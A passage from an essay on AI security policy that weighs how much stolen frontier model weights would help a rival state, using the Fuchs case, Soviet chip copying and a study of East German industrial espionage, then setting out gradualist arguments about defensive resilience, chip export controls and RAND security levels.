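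Klaus Fuchs's espionage is the best historical case for the idea that a brief gain from theft can have permanent effects, but it is a poor match for stolen weights. Fuchs supplied a design, which is closer to know-how, and the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief with a model's weights would have the finished product and could be using it within weeks. But physicists knew in advance which step would give a country the bomb, whereas nobody knows whether AI has a comparable threshold or which model would cross it.

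Gradualists can point to Soviet computer chips. According to Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), Soviet officials decided in the 1960s to copy American chips as exactly as possible. Intel launched its 8080 processor in 1974, and a Soviet computer was using a copy by 1979, a year after Intel had launched the more powerful 8086. Miller argues that the policy kept Soviet industry behind, because its engineers were always working from old American designs.

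Soviet factories lacked the pure materials and precise machines that American ones had, so having an Intel chip, or even its plans, did not enable them to make millions of good ones. Model weights need no manufacturing, so a stolen copy is identical to the victim's model and starts out just as capable. The comparison with chips works better for stolen training methods, because a thief has to put them into practice with its own chips, data and engineers.

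A statistical study is more informative than a single case, which can be chosen to suit an argument. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used records from East Germany's foreign intelligence service that list more than 150,000 pieces of scientific and technical information its informants sent home from 1970 to 1989. They matched these to 16 industrial sectors and compared each sector's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, with that of its West German counterpart. The gap narrowed more in sectors that had received more stolen information for their size. They estimated that without the espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

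Two decades of constant spying therefore produced a modest gain, and East Germany remained far behind. The average theft presumably achieved very little. But most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items, and it was greatest in sectors already close to the West German level. A frontier model would be an unusually valuable item, and China's AI companies are close to the frontier, so both findings suggest that China would gain more from stealing one than the East German average implies.

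The study is not conclusive evidence about AI. East German factories had to turn stolen documents into products in a planned economy with restricted access to Western equipment, while a stolen model can be used almost immediately. Productivity figures also leave out the value of military secrets, and an average over 20 years would not show whether a particular theft came at a decisive moment.

### What gradualists would protect first

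Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI creates risks of misuse and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they object to making this the main defence. If restricting access gains only a few months, they argue, governments should use those months to prepare for when everyone has the same abilities. They would fund AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better checks on orders of synthetic DNA. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reduces the policy advice to two goals, improving resilience and promoting diffusion.

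Better defences work against every attacker. In the earlier example of 1,000 software flaws, raising the share that defenders fix each month from 5% to 30% roughly halved what a thief could do with a stolen model. Those repairs would also stop an attacker who used a free model a year later, which preventing the theft would not do.

Gradualists find export controls on chips harder to judge. If AI's benefits depend on using it widely, a country with few chips gains less from any model, stolen or not, which is an argument for the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them a modest and reasonable way to keep a lead in innovation, but think they do much less to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because open-weight models are so close behind the leading ones.

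On this view, weights still need protection, particularly against criminals, terrorists and employees who might leak them. These people could not build a frontier model, and a copy without safeguards could do great harm before an equally capable open-weight model appeared. This makes it easy to justify bringing a company up to RAND's level 3, which covers most of these attackers.

The long and expensive effort to reach security level 5 is harder to justify. If a company can already stop everyone else, only the most capable states could break in, and China, the most likely of them to try, would probably have an equally good model within months anyway. A gradualist could reasonably spend that money on repairing software or helping hospitals use AI.

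Level 5 security would probably take years to build, and even Dean's faster estimate, 12 months from level 3, assumed that the government made it a top priority. The case against starting now therefore depends on no runaway progress happening in the meantime. Narayanan would have governments regulate fully autonomous self-improvement directly. That would make a model worth that much protection less likely to exist, but American rules would not bind a foreign state. Even Erdil's estimate of a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years is high enough to justify starting the slowest parts of the work now.
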